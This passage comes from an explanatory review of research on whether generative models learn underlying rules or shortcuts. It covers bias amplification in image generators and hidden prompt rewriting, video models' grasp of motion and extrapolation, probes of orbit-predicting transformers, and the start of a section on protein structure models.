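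Adjusting the last step also cannot supply a core feature that the network never learned, as with the cars and trucks when the training data had no exceptions. Sun and colleagues warn that a model that overfits to a shortcut is hard to adapt even if its probabilities are well calibrated. They therefore build the correction into training, so that the network learns as if every combination of label and spurious feature were equally common.

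Prior correction also fails when the link between the core feature and the label changes, as it would if a model trained on Mount Sinai's liberal labels were used at a hospital with stricter ones. Correcting for a new rate shifts the score of every scan in a group by the same amount, so it can't adjust only the scans whose label has changed.

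## Do image generators copy the bias in their data or enlarge it?

A generator that fitted its training data perfectly would copy the bias in that data without enlarging it, but many papers report that image generators do enlarge it. If they do, balancing the data would not be enough to remove the bias, because part of it would come from the training method or from how people run the trained model.

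### Measuring a generator's alignment rate

Researchers estimate the alignment rate by generating many images from the same prompt, identifying the spurious feature in each and counting the bias-aligned images. When there are several labels, Roos and colleagues generate the same number of images for each and pool the counts. A person or another model can identify the feature. For digits on coloured backgrounds, a program can compare the average colour with the one assigned to each digit. For faces, Roos and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether the person was male.

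The Clopper–Pearson method turns such a count into a confidence interval by finding the lowest and highest true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Suppose the training data have an alignment rate of 95% and 97 of 100 generated images are bias-aligned. The 95% confidence interval runs from 91.5% to 99.4%, so the generator may only be copying its data. If 970 of 1,000 images are bias-aligned, the interval narrows to between 95.7% and 98.0%, which is evidence of amplification.

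The interval does not cover labelling errors. If a labeller gets 2% of the images in each class wrong, a true rate of 95% would appear as 93.2%. Using the same labeller on the training images helps, provided it makes mistakes equally often on real and generated images.

Many audits compare generated images with real-world statistics instead of the training data. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) cites one in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. Such a comparison shows that the images misrepresent the workforce, but not whether the generator amplified the bias in its training data. If women make up 15% of real engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training images, a generator that produced 15% women would match the workforce while amplifying the bias in its data, and one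 that produced 25% would copy its data faithfully but not match the workforce.

### Engineers with and without gender words

About 10% of the engineers drawn by Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, are women, compared with 25% of the engineers in its training images. Smith and colleagues use these figures to illustrate amplification, but Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), who reported them in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, concluded that most of the gap is not amplification.

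They tested 62 occupations with four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. For comparison, they took 500 images per occupation from LAION, the web collection that Stable Diffusion learned from, choosing images whose captions named the occupation. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified the people in both sets as men or women. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, amplification in percentage points is:

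A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers this gives 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But the prompts never mentioned the person's gender, while on average 59.5% of the training captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of the rest. The prompts resemble only the captions that don't mention gender, and the generator's 10% matches the share of women in those images.

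The training captions and the prompts differed in more than gender words. Captions containing "president" often referred to the heads of companies and associations, whereas the short prompt mostly produced heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions whose wording was closest to the prompts. In a final test, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
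|---|---|
| Short prompts against all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts against captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts against the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts against similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |
| Captions as prompts, all captions | 0.68 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using the captions as prompts removes most of the rest. The figure of 0.68 understates the remaining amplification, because many of those captions state the person's gender and the generator produced that gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a better estimate of the amplification that remains when prompts and captions are identical.

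With short prompts, the measured amplification that remains after both corrections depends on the wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", and for two of the four prompts the average could not be distinguished from zero. What remains may be real amplification, or it may come from other differences between prompts and captions that the matching missed.

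Smith and colleagues repeat the figures of 10% and 25% without this correction and say that generators often exaggerate the skews in their data. The study they cite supports a much smaller effect. The correction makes no difference to a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it changes the explanation. Most of the gap comes from a distribution shift between training captions and the prompts people write. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts more closely.

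### Same model, different sampler

Seshadri and colleagues varied the text but not the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image. Roos and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and changed only its sampling settings.

The first setting was the strength of guidance, w, which multiplies the difference between the predictions made with and without the label. Setting w to 0 turns guidance off. With two digits on red and green backgrounds, stronger guidance raised the alignment rate from below the training data's level to above it. The same trained model can therefore reduce or amplify a bias, depending on the value of w the user chooses.

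Roos and colleagues found the same upward trend on a dataset of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. But they give that dataset's alignment rate as 95% in the text and 99.5% in two figure captions, so the results on digits are better evidence of where generators go from reducing bias to amplifying it.

Guidance can also suppress a class's most common feature. In a version with ten digits and ten colours, strong guidance amplified the pure, saturated colours assigned to the digits 0 to 5, such as red and cyan. It underrepresented the colours assigned to 6 to 9, and the grey assigned to 9 disappeared altogether. Guidance pushes an image away from the average of all classes. The average colour here was grey, so guidance removed grey even from the digit that usually had it.

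Bias also grew with the number of sampling steps. Roos and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. As the steps increased, the alignment rate rose from 0.949 to 0.987, so the share of bias-conflicting portraits fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. A score that predicts how much people like an image levelled off early, while the bias kept growing. Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the alignment rate for lawyers in the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the bias exceeded that in the data.

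The third setting was fresh noise, which some samplers add between denoising steps. Roos and colleagues expected it to help the model reach rarer images and so reduce bias. In their experiments with coloured digits, more noise raised the alignment rate instead. The noise had an effect mainly in the middle steps, when the background colour was taking shape, and little effect at the very start or end.

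One suggested explanation for amplification is that most paths from noise to image lead to bias-aligned results, so a random jump will probably land on one of those. This is not enough to explain it. If 95 paths lead to the usual colour and 5 to the rare one, the totals stay the same as long as each rare path is 19 times as likely to switch as each usual one. An ideal sampler keeps that balance. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that, with exact predictions and continuous time, the amount of fresh noise does not change the output distribution. The effect must therefore come from errors in the network's predictions or from the finite step size.

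Numerical error may also explain the effect of using few steps. Roos and colleagues suggest that large early steps push images off their usual paths, and that later steps then pull some of them toward rare but realistic results. They argue that the distribution a model has learned is what it produces with a very large number of steps. By that standard, some of the low alignment rates at fast settings result from approximation errors that happen to reduce bias. A report of amplification means little unless it gives the sampler, number of steps and guidance strength.

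### Why guidance can raise the alignment rate

A formula for an idealised version of guidance shows how strong the effect could be. As *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains, guidance replaces the distribution of images x for a label y with a tilted one:

p̃(x | y) ∝ p(x | y) · [p(x | y) / p(x)]ʷ

The ratio in brackets is large for images that are more common under the label than in general, so guidance favours whatever is distinctive of the label.

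Suppose zeros and ones are equally common and the alignment rate is 0.9. Let x stand for the background colour alone. Among zeros, red has a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1, while across both digits each colour has a probability of 0.5. Without guidance, the odds of red for a zero are 9 to 1. The ratio in brackets is 1.8 for red and 0.2 for green, so each unit of w multiplies the odds by 9. At w = 1 the odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8% red. At w = 2 they are 729 to 1, or 99.9%.

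If x is the whole image, however, the tilt leaves the alignment rate at 90%. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(y | x) / p(y), the probability of the label given the image divided by how common the label is. A clear picture of a zero is certainly a zero on either background, so the ratio is 1/0.5, or 2, for both colours. This ideal guidance amplifies a spurious feature only to the extent that the feature gives information about the label that the rest of the image doesn't.

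Guidance may well amplify colour bias in the early steps of sampling. Roos and colleagues observed that the background colour emerged first, when the images were still very noisy. If the colour is visible and the shape isn't, the colour is the best available clue to the label, and guidance strengthens it. This would explain why guidance amplified the bias even though the finished digits were easy to recognise, but Roos and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

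Real samplers only approximate the tilted distribution. In an experiment with simple bell-shaped clusters of data, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found that samples guided at w = 5 clustered too tightly and that some landed where the original data were rare. Stronger guidance can thus make images both less varied and less realistic.

Pfrommer and colleagues calculated exactly what a guided sampler produces in a simplified case. They assumed that the model predicts more crudely without a label than with one, and represented the prediction without a label by a single bell curve. Their solution can be applied to a one-dimensional feature with two well-separated values, one of which has a 10% share. The sampler adds no noise after the start, so the starting value determines the result.

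Starting values follow a bell curve, and without guidance the lowest 10%, those more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, lead to the rare value. Guidance multiplies the boundary's distance from the average by √(1 + w). At w = 1, the boundary is 1.81 standard deviations below the average and only 3.5% of starting values lie beyond it, so the common value's share rises from 90% to 96.5%. This amplification is substantial, though smaller than under the tilted distribution, where the share reaches 98.8%.

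The same theory predicts that guidance exaggerates the features typical of a prompt and pulls images toward the one the generator would produce if it started with no noise. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image generators, but the pull toward a single image was limited.

### Finding biases nobody thought to test for

Estimating an alignment rate requires someone to name the spurious feature first. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, let a language model look for prompts that produce a strong skew. The language model writes a prompt word by word under instructions not to mention gender or race. At each word, the search keeps the candidates with the highest score:

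score = log p(prompt) + λ · log p(attribute | prompt)

The first term favours natural text, and the second, weighted by λ, favours prompts whose images show a chosen attribute, such as being male. Simple classifiers estimate the second term from the image generator's internal activations over several runs, so the method works only on models whose internals are accessible.

Adding a few words to a prompt could greatly change the gender balance of the images. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Prompts for an artist produced men in 58% of images. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced women in 84% of images.

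The search also exposed skews in a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained to balance gender. Men made up 49% of the people it drew from ordinary test prompts, but 76% of those it drew from the search's prompts. The test prompts resembled those used to retrain the model, so its apparent balance did not extend to more detailed descriptions. When the search aimed for women instead, it reached only 42%.

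Some of the prompts came close to naming the gender. Plitsis and colleagues removed revealing prompts before they calculated these averages, but their published examples include an engineer in a red dress and a doctor committed to "her" patient. The search also looks for extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. Nobody compared the prompts with similar training captions, so the generator may have copied these associations without enlarging them.

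Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, look for the opposite problem, features that a generator can draw but rarely does. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the generator's internal activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature then gets a score:

score = d · (1 − ν)

Here ν is how often the feature is active across images from one prompt, and d is how much the images that activate it differ from the average image, both scaled from 0 to 1. The score includes d because frequency alone would also pick out meaningless noise. A language model then describes the images that activate the highest-scoring features most strongly.

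For doctors, the method found women, but also framed portraits and medical charts in the background. In images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from prompts about professions, the attributes it found appeared about 20% of the time, compared with 94% for attributes found by an earlier method that looks for dominant features. In a study, 25 participants saw the rare attributes in an average of 0.7 to 2.6 of every 10 images, depending on the profession.

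Sreelatha and colleagues define rare attributes by the generator's output alone. Their method cannot find a group that the generator never learned to represent. Rarity in the output also does not show that the generator amplified a bias, since framed portraits of doctors, for example, may be just as rare in the training data. The method is useful for deciding what to measure, but testing for amplification still requires comparing the output with the training data.

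Biases can also arise from combinations of words. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, propose a bias adherence score for prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". A text encoder turns each word into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. Each word i gets a weight based on its similarity to the main noun m and to the average vector p for one gender:

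weight of i = exp((cos(m, i) + cos(p, i)) / τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights differ. B is the share of the total weight that comes from the context words, here "pink" and "hat", rather than from the noun "assistant". The score is the largest difference between B and 0.5 for either gender. It is zero when the noun and its context contribute equally.

The score shows whether an association comes mainly from the noun or from its context, but does not measure how unequal the images will be, so Li and colleagues measured that from counts of generated images. Adding a scarf to the prompt raised their measure of gender imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while adding a briefcase reduced the imbalance for secretaries. Images with pink hats also tended to include green fields and trees, probably because few people wear pink hats in an office. A test that uses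 only the name of an occupation would miss these effects.

### Prompts that users never see

Many commercial systems add another possible source of bias by having a language model expand or rewrite the user's prompt before they generate an image. Users usually cannot turn this off, and web interfaces typically don't show them the new text. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audited this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and in Google's Imagen 4, whose programming interfaces reveal the rewritten prompts.

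They wrote 280 English prompts for everyday subjects, such as "a living room". For each of 31 combinations of language and place, they translated the prompts and added the place, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They then measured how much the rewritten text differed from the version with no place, using one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors. The average distance was smallest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31, and reached 0.47 for Finland. Language may explain some of this difference, because the prompts for the United States were in English, like the baseline, while those for Finland were translations.

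For each place, Urman and colleagues found the ten most distinctive words that the rewriting added and counted how many of the 280 prompts received at least one of them. In Swiss and Nordic contexts, between 77% and 96% of the prompts did, although they covered subjects as different as politics, advertising and family life. The added words included snow and birches for Finland, chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico.

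These words could match stereotypes that the image generator would have produced anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues took English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. They gave the original and rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2, two generators that do not rewrite prompts, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the images, and the researchers compared the words in its descriptions.

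The rewritten prompts made the images more stereotyped. A measure of how narrow and repetitive the distinctive vocabulary was rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only after the prompts were rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the image generators drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts. Rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

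This is good evidence that rewriting prompts causes some of the stereotyping, since each generator received both the original and the rewritten version of the same prompt. The evidence covers only GPT-Image's rewriting and four English-speaking contexts, although a smaller test on Switzerland also separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation. The vision-language model may have its own biases, but it described both sets of images.

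Prompt rewriting also makes amplification harder to measure. Longer prompts may resemble training captions more closely, which could reduce the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found. But a language model chooses the details that the user left out, so an image generator could match its training data for the rewritten prompt and still produce a more stereotyped picture than the user's own words would have. Auditors need the rewritten prompts to separate the language model's effect from the image generator's, and companies can withhold them. Urman and colleagues had planned to include a system from xAI but had to drop it when the company stopped providing the rewritten prompts.

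## Does more data teach video models the laws of motion?

A video generator has a stricter task than an image generator. Once the first few frames show how fast a ball is rolling, the laws of motion determine where it should be in every later frame. OpenAI suggested in its 2024 report on Sora, its video generator, that such models could become simulators of the world. Proponents hope that enough data will eventually force a model to find the rule behind the motions it sees, because it cannot store every possible motion. Sceptics think a model may instead keep matching each new case to the most similar training example. That would be a shortcut, because it works where training examples are plentiful and fails beyond them.

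### Balls in a simulator

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video diffusion models from scratch on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, so they knew what the models had seen. The videos showed three kinds of event: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity. The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main models had 22.5 million to 310 million parameters. Each model received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

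A program then located the balls in the generated frames and calculated their velocities. The error is the average difference between these velocities and the simulator's. Even the simulator's own videos of a rolling ball have an error of 0.010, because the program measures positions from pixels.

In training, the balls had speeds between 1 and 4 and radii between 0.7 and 1.5. On new videos within these ranges, the error for a rolling ball fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most, which is nearly the limit of the measurement. Outside the ranges, with speeds up to 6 and radii from 0.3 to 2, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million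 videos. Errors for the other two events were also large outside the training range and did not shrink steadily with scale.

Kang and colleagues checked several other explanations. The models work on compressed video, but compressing and restoring the true videos raised the error only to 0.0105. Supplying the starting conditions of a collision as numbers or text did not help, and text made the errors outside the training range considerably worse. Pretraining on ordinary video did not help either. Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available model that they fine-tuned on the rolling-ball videos, had an error of 0.051 within the training ranges and 0.908 outside them.

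The third condition tested new combinations of familiar objects. It used another simulator, PHYRE, in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each combination. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

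| Model size | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million parameters | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million parameters | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million parameters | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million parameters | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of videos. The experiment increased both together, so it can't fully separate the two effects. But variety is the more likely cause, because all the models trained for the same number of steps and six combinations were already enough for good results on familiar scenes.

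These percentages cannot be compared with the velocity errors, because the judges relied on first impressions and did not check whether the outcome was correct. In some videos, for example, a ball was about as wide as a gap, and the model generated a believable outcome that differed from the simulator's.

### Why combinations improved and extrapolation did not

Further experiments with rolling balls help explain the difference. Kang and colleagues left a range of speeds out of the training data but used 200,000 videos in every experiment. When the model had seen only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, it tended to speed up or slow down balls in between until their speeds resembled those of one of the two groups. When the gap was narrower, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Including a few speeds from the middle of the gap also helped.

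Collisions between two balls gave a similar result. The model predicted the motion well for unseen pairs of starting speeds inside the region enclosed by the training pairs, and badly for pairs outside it.

New combinations of objects are more like the cases surrounded by training data. Even the smallest training set included every pair of object types, and each added combination narrowed the gaps between training and test scenes. By contrast, adding millions of videos with speeds between 1 and 4 brings the data no closer to a speed of 6. More data helps when it fills such gaps, much as shared examples helped with fragmented robot data.

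In another test, Kang and colleagues looked at cases outside the training data. They trained a model on balls rolling from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then showed it slower ones. The model tended to speed them up. When the training set also included mirror images of the videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction after the three frames the model was given. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched them to the mirrored videos. A slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so in pixels it may look about as close to a ball moving left as to one moving right, even though a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

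### When two attributes conflict

Kang and colleagues tested which properties decide the match by putting pairs of attributes in conflict. In one experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. The test videos began with three frames of a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the model then immediately turned the blue ball into a square or the red square into a ball, keeping the colour and changing the shape to the one paired with it in training.

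A rule that objects keep their shape would have fitted the training videos just as well, so the data do not fully explain the result. Other pairings gave an overall order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. The order stayed the same when Kang and colleagues replaced the network that compresses the video.

Some parts of this order are better supported than others. Colour clearly overrode velocity, and slow balls sped up if their colour had been paired with high speed in training. But when Kang and colleagues varied size and velocity continuously, the model usually preserved both and favoured size only slightly at the extremes. It also combined colour and size correctly most of the time. In a control test where all the balls were red, nothing competed with size or speed, and the predictions remained accurate.

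Kang and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the attribute whose change would alter the most pixels, which would make colour a more available cue than shape. Recolouring a ball changes its whole surface, while turning it into a square mostly changes the corners. They tested this by replacing the square with a ring, because turning a ring into a ball also changes the pixels in its centre. The model then no longer always preserved colour, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. The ranking of attributes therefore depends on how they appear in the image and is not a fixed property of video models.

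### Accurate orbits, inconsistent forces

Accurate predictions do not prove that a model has learned a law. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those orbits by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

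In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of a planet and its sun determine what happens next. Together they make up the system's state. Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe to test whether a model uses this state when it learns something new:

1. Create many small datasets in which the answer is some function of the state. For the orbits, they made 100, each with a different linear function.
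2. Fine-tune the original model separately on each dataset.
3. Give all the fine-tuned models the same new inputs and record their answers.
4. For every pair of inputs, measure how closely the answers agree across the datasets.
5. Compare this agreement with that of an ideal learner that receives the true state directly.

For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the agreement in the orbit experiment is:

agreement = − average over datasets of (answer for xᵢ − answer for xⱼ)²

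The orbit model should give nearly the same answer for two planets in nearly the same state, whichever function it has just learned, and should usually give different answers for planets in very different states. It often did the opposite in both cases.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not contain r. For a model trained on the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

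Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit model uses piecemeal rules instead of one law. There is strong evidence that the forces predicted by the fine-tuned model do not follow Newton's law. The evidence that the model has a separate rule for each sample is weaker, because a formula search applied to poor predictions may just fit their errors.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what a model may learn instead. They took models that predicted legal moves well and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board from the moves played so far. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The models had learned enough about the board to predict a legal move, which was all their original training required.

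### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to assumptions built into the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised list of numbers, so neighbouring positions started out no more related than distant ones. After training, a linear readout of these numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents position this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore gravity. In smaller experiments, more data improved the representation, but the gains slowed markedly as the dataset grew. Using fewer bins helped much more.

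They first replaced the binned coordinates with continuous ones. This made small errors build up until the predicted planets flew away or fell into the sun, so they also added noise to the positions during training to teach the model to recover from errors. With both changes and well-chosen settings, the continuous model predicted orbits better than the binned one at every amount of data they tried.

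But it still did not represent forces precisely. That took a third change, which was to let the model see only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position r approximately as:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull, with GM setting its strength. A model given only two positions has to calculate that pull, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

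The internal activations fitted this account. When the model saw two positions, a linear readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's measurements with an R² of about 0.9. When it saw 100 positions, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The model that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would not favour the force-based solution. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues and did not run the inductive bias probe.

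Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that a probe that relies on fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to detect, because fine-tuning changes the model. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained model unchanged and trained only a linear readout of its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the forces predicted by the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. A linear readout of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the force was easier to recover from the model's activations.

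They attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, while the original training set covered a wide range. After fine-tuning, the activations contained less information about a planet's speed and distance but just as much about mass. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. A model of exploding stars had predicted its simulations poorly, and a linear readout of its activations could not recover the energy of the gas. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the model the task during the test.

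These results show that the orbit model contained information about force, but not that it used this information to predict orbits. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted had a 1/r² term alongside other terms and only approximated Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that a readout can't be used to determine which of several recoverable quantities a model relies on. Their probe tests what a model does when it learns a new task, and a model that stops using distance as soon as narrow data allow it does not have a strong bias towards Newton's law. The probe is therefore good evidence of how a model will adapt, but poor evidence of what it contained beforehand.

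### Large video models in late 2026

The experiments above used fairly small models in simplified worlds. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much more general models that generate video from an image and a prompt, including models from MiniMax, Nvidia and Tencent. It did not test closed commercial services such as Veo, Sora and Kling. The prompts described everyday scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, and specified the gravity, friction or starting speed.

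To measure the physics of a generated video, the researchers replayed the scene in a simulator with many values of one quantity and chose the value that best reproduced the video's motion. They kept the clearest results from each scene. For correct videos, this method had errors of 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed. The lowest errors among the ten models were 73.5%, 68.7% and 53.5%, respectively. Changing the gravity in the prompt had almost no consistent effect on the gravity in the video. When one prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², the objects fell at 11.8 m/s², which is closer to Earth's 9.8 m/s².

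They also tested pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. With detailed prompts that often described what should happen, the best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged. With prompts that left out the outcome, no model exceeded 12%. The models may have failed partly because they had trouble connecting a number in the prompt to the motion, so these results don't show that they have learned nothing about how objects fall on Earth.

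Three of the ten models had received extra training meant to improve their motion or geometry, with uneven results. One of them, PhysRVG, had a lower friction error than its base model, but its gravity error was higher (140%, up from 95%) and its objects barely moved. Fine-tuning another copy of that base model on simulated videos with known physical values worked better. On types of interaction left out of the fine-tuning, the gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and the speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. But those interactions involved familiar objects and values, so, like the new combinations in PHYRE, they test only whether a model can recombine what it has seen.

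Another approach is to reward a model for obeying a law that a program can check. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, applied it to Open-Sora, an openly available video model, after fine-tuning it on 50,000 simulated videos of objects falling, flying or sliding on ramps. All these motions have constant acceleration. If φₜ is the movement of each pixel between frame t and the next, then:

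φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁ ≈ 0

The penalty grew as a generated video departed further from this equation. A motionless or empty scene satisfies the equation, and when the researchers used this penalty alone, objects began to vanish. They prevented this by adding a second penalty when the video looked different from a simulated reference video.

Together the two penalties improved five measures of motion and appearance by an average of 9.75% under familiar conditions and 8.6% with greater heights, higher speeds and steeper ramps. The velocity error in the unfamiliar conditions fell from 0.423 to 0.382, still well above the 0.279 the model scored in familiar conditions without the penalties. Any constant acceleration satisfies the equation, so it cannot teach a model how strong gravity is.

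The best evidence against simple example matching comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They adapted six large pretrained video models to 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling, using the ordinary training loss with no term for physics. Before this, none of the six could generate a normal swing. Afterwards, the researchers looked for a subtle effect. A real pendulum takes longer to swing when it swings further. For a maximum angle θ₀, in radians, and a period Tₙ for very small swings, the period is approximately:

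T ≈ Tₙ · (1 + θ₀²/16)

A swing of 60° therefore takes about 7% longer than one of 10°. Most of the training swings were small, and the nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of their squared displacement. Yet five of the six models reproduced the effect when given two seconds of a true swing. The effect mostly survived when the researchers substituted a swing whose period didn't depend on the angle, so the models weren't just copying the rhythm of those two seconds. Given a single frame, only Wan reproduced the effect, and some of the other models left the lamp motionless at 60°. A model can thus reproduce a law when given a video of the motion but fail when it has to infer the motion from a still image.

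Four of the models also extrapolated to lamps shorter and longer than any in training. In all or nearly all the tests, the swings they generated matched the new length better than the nearest training length. Two small models without video pretraining fitted familiar cases about twice as accurately as Wan, but extrapolated in at most half of the tests. When shown several lamps, these two models merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had always hung in training.

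This result limits but doesn't overturn Kang and colleagues' conclusion. The new lamps' lengths differed from the nearest training length by only 14% to 17%, which changes the period by about 8%, whereas the fastest balls rolled 50% faster than any in training. Pretraining on ordinary video seems to have helped with the lamps, but Stable Video Diffusion, an older model, still failed on the rolling balls despite such pretraining. Brief events also remained difficult. When Li, Wang and colleagues adapted Wan to a block rocking on a shaking floor, the generated block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have each time it hit the ground.

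## Do protein structure models learn physics or recall known structures?

Protein structure models, like video models, raise the question of whether they learn physics or recall training examples. The same physical forces hold every drug in place on its protein, so a model that had learned them should also work on drug-protein pairs unlike any in its training data, while a model that mostly recalls known structures should fail on those pairs.

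A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on its surface. Docking programs, the older method, start from a known protein shape and search for the position where the small molecule, or ligand, fits best according to a physics-based formula. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. The user enters the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. A database search adds an alignment of related sequences, which helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. One part of the network uses these inputs to predict which parts of the protein and ligand are close together. A diffusion model then generates the positions of all the atoms.

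These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. The archive is an uneven sample of proteins. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, note that it consists mostly of proteins that fold and crystallise, often measured at very low temperatures. Researchers also study the same targets repeatedly. In one collection of 2,600 recent structures, 171 show the main protease of the Covid-19 virus with different small molecules in the same pocket.

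The usual measure of a predicted ligand position, or pose, is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD):

RMSD = √(average of dᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i. A pose normally counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångström (Å), a little longer than a typical bond between two carbon atoms. Stricter tests also require physical validity, which means realistic bond lengths, no overlapping atoms and the correct handedness.

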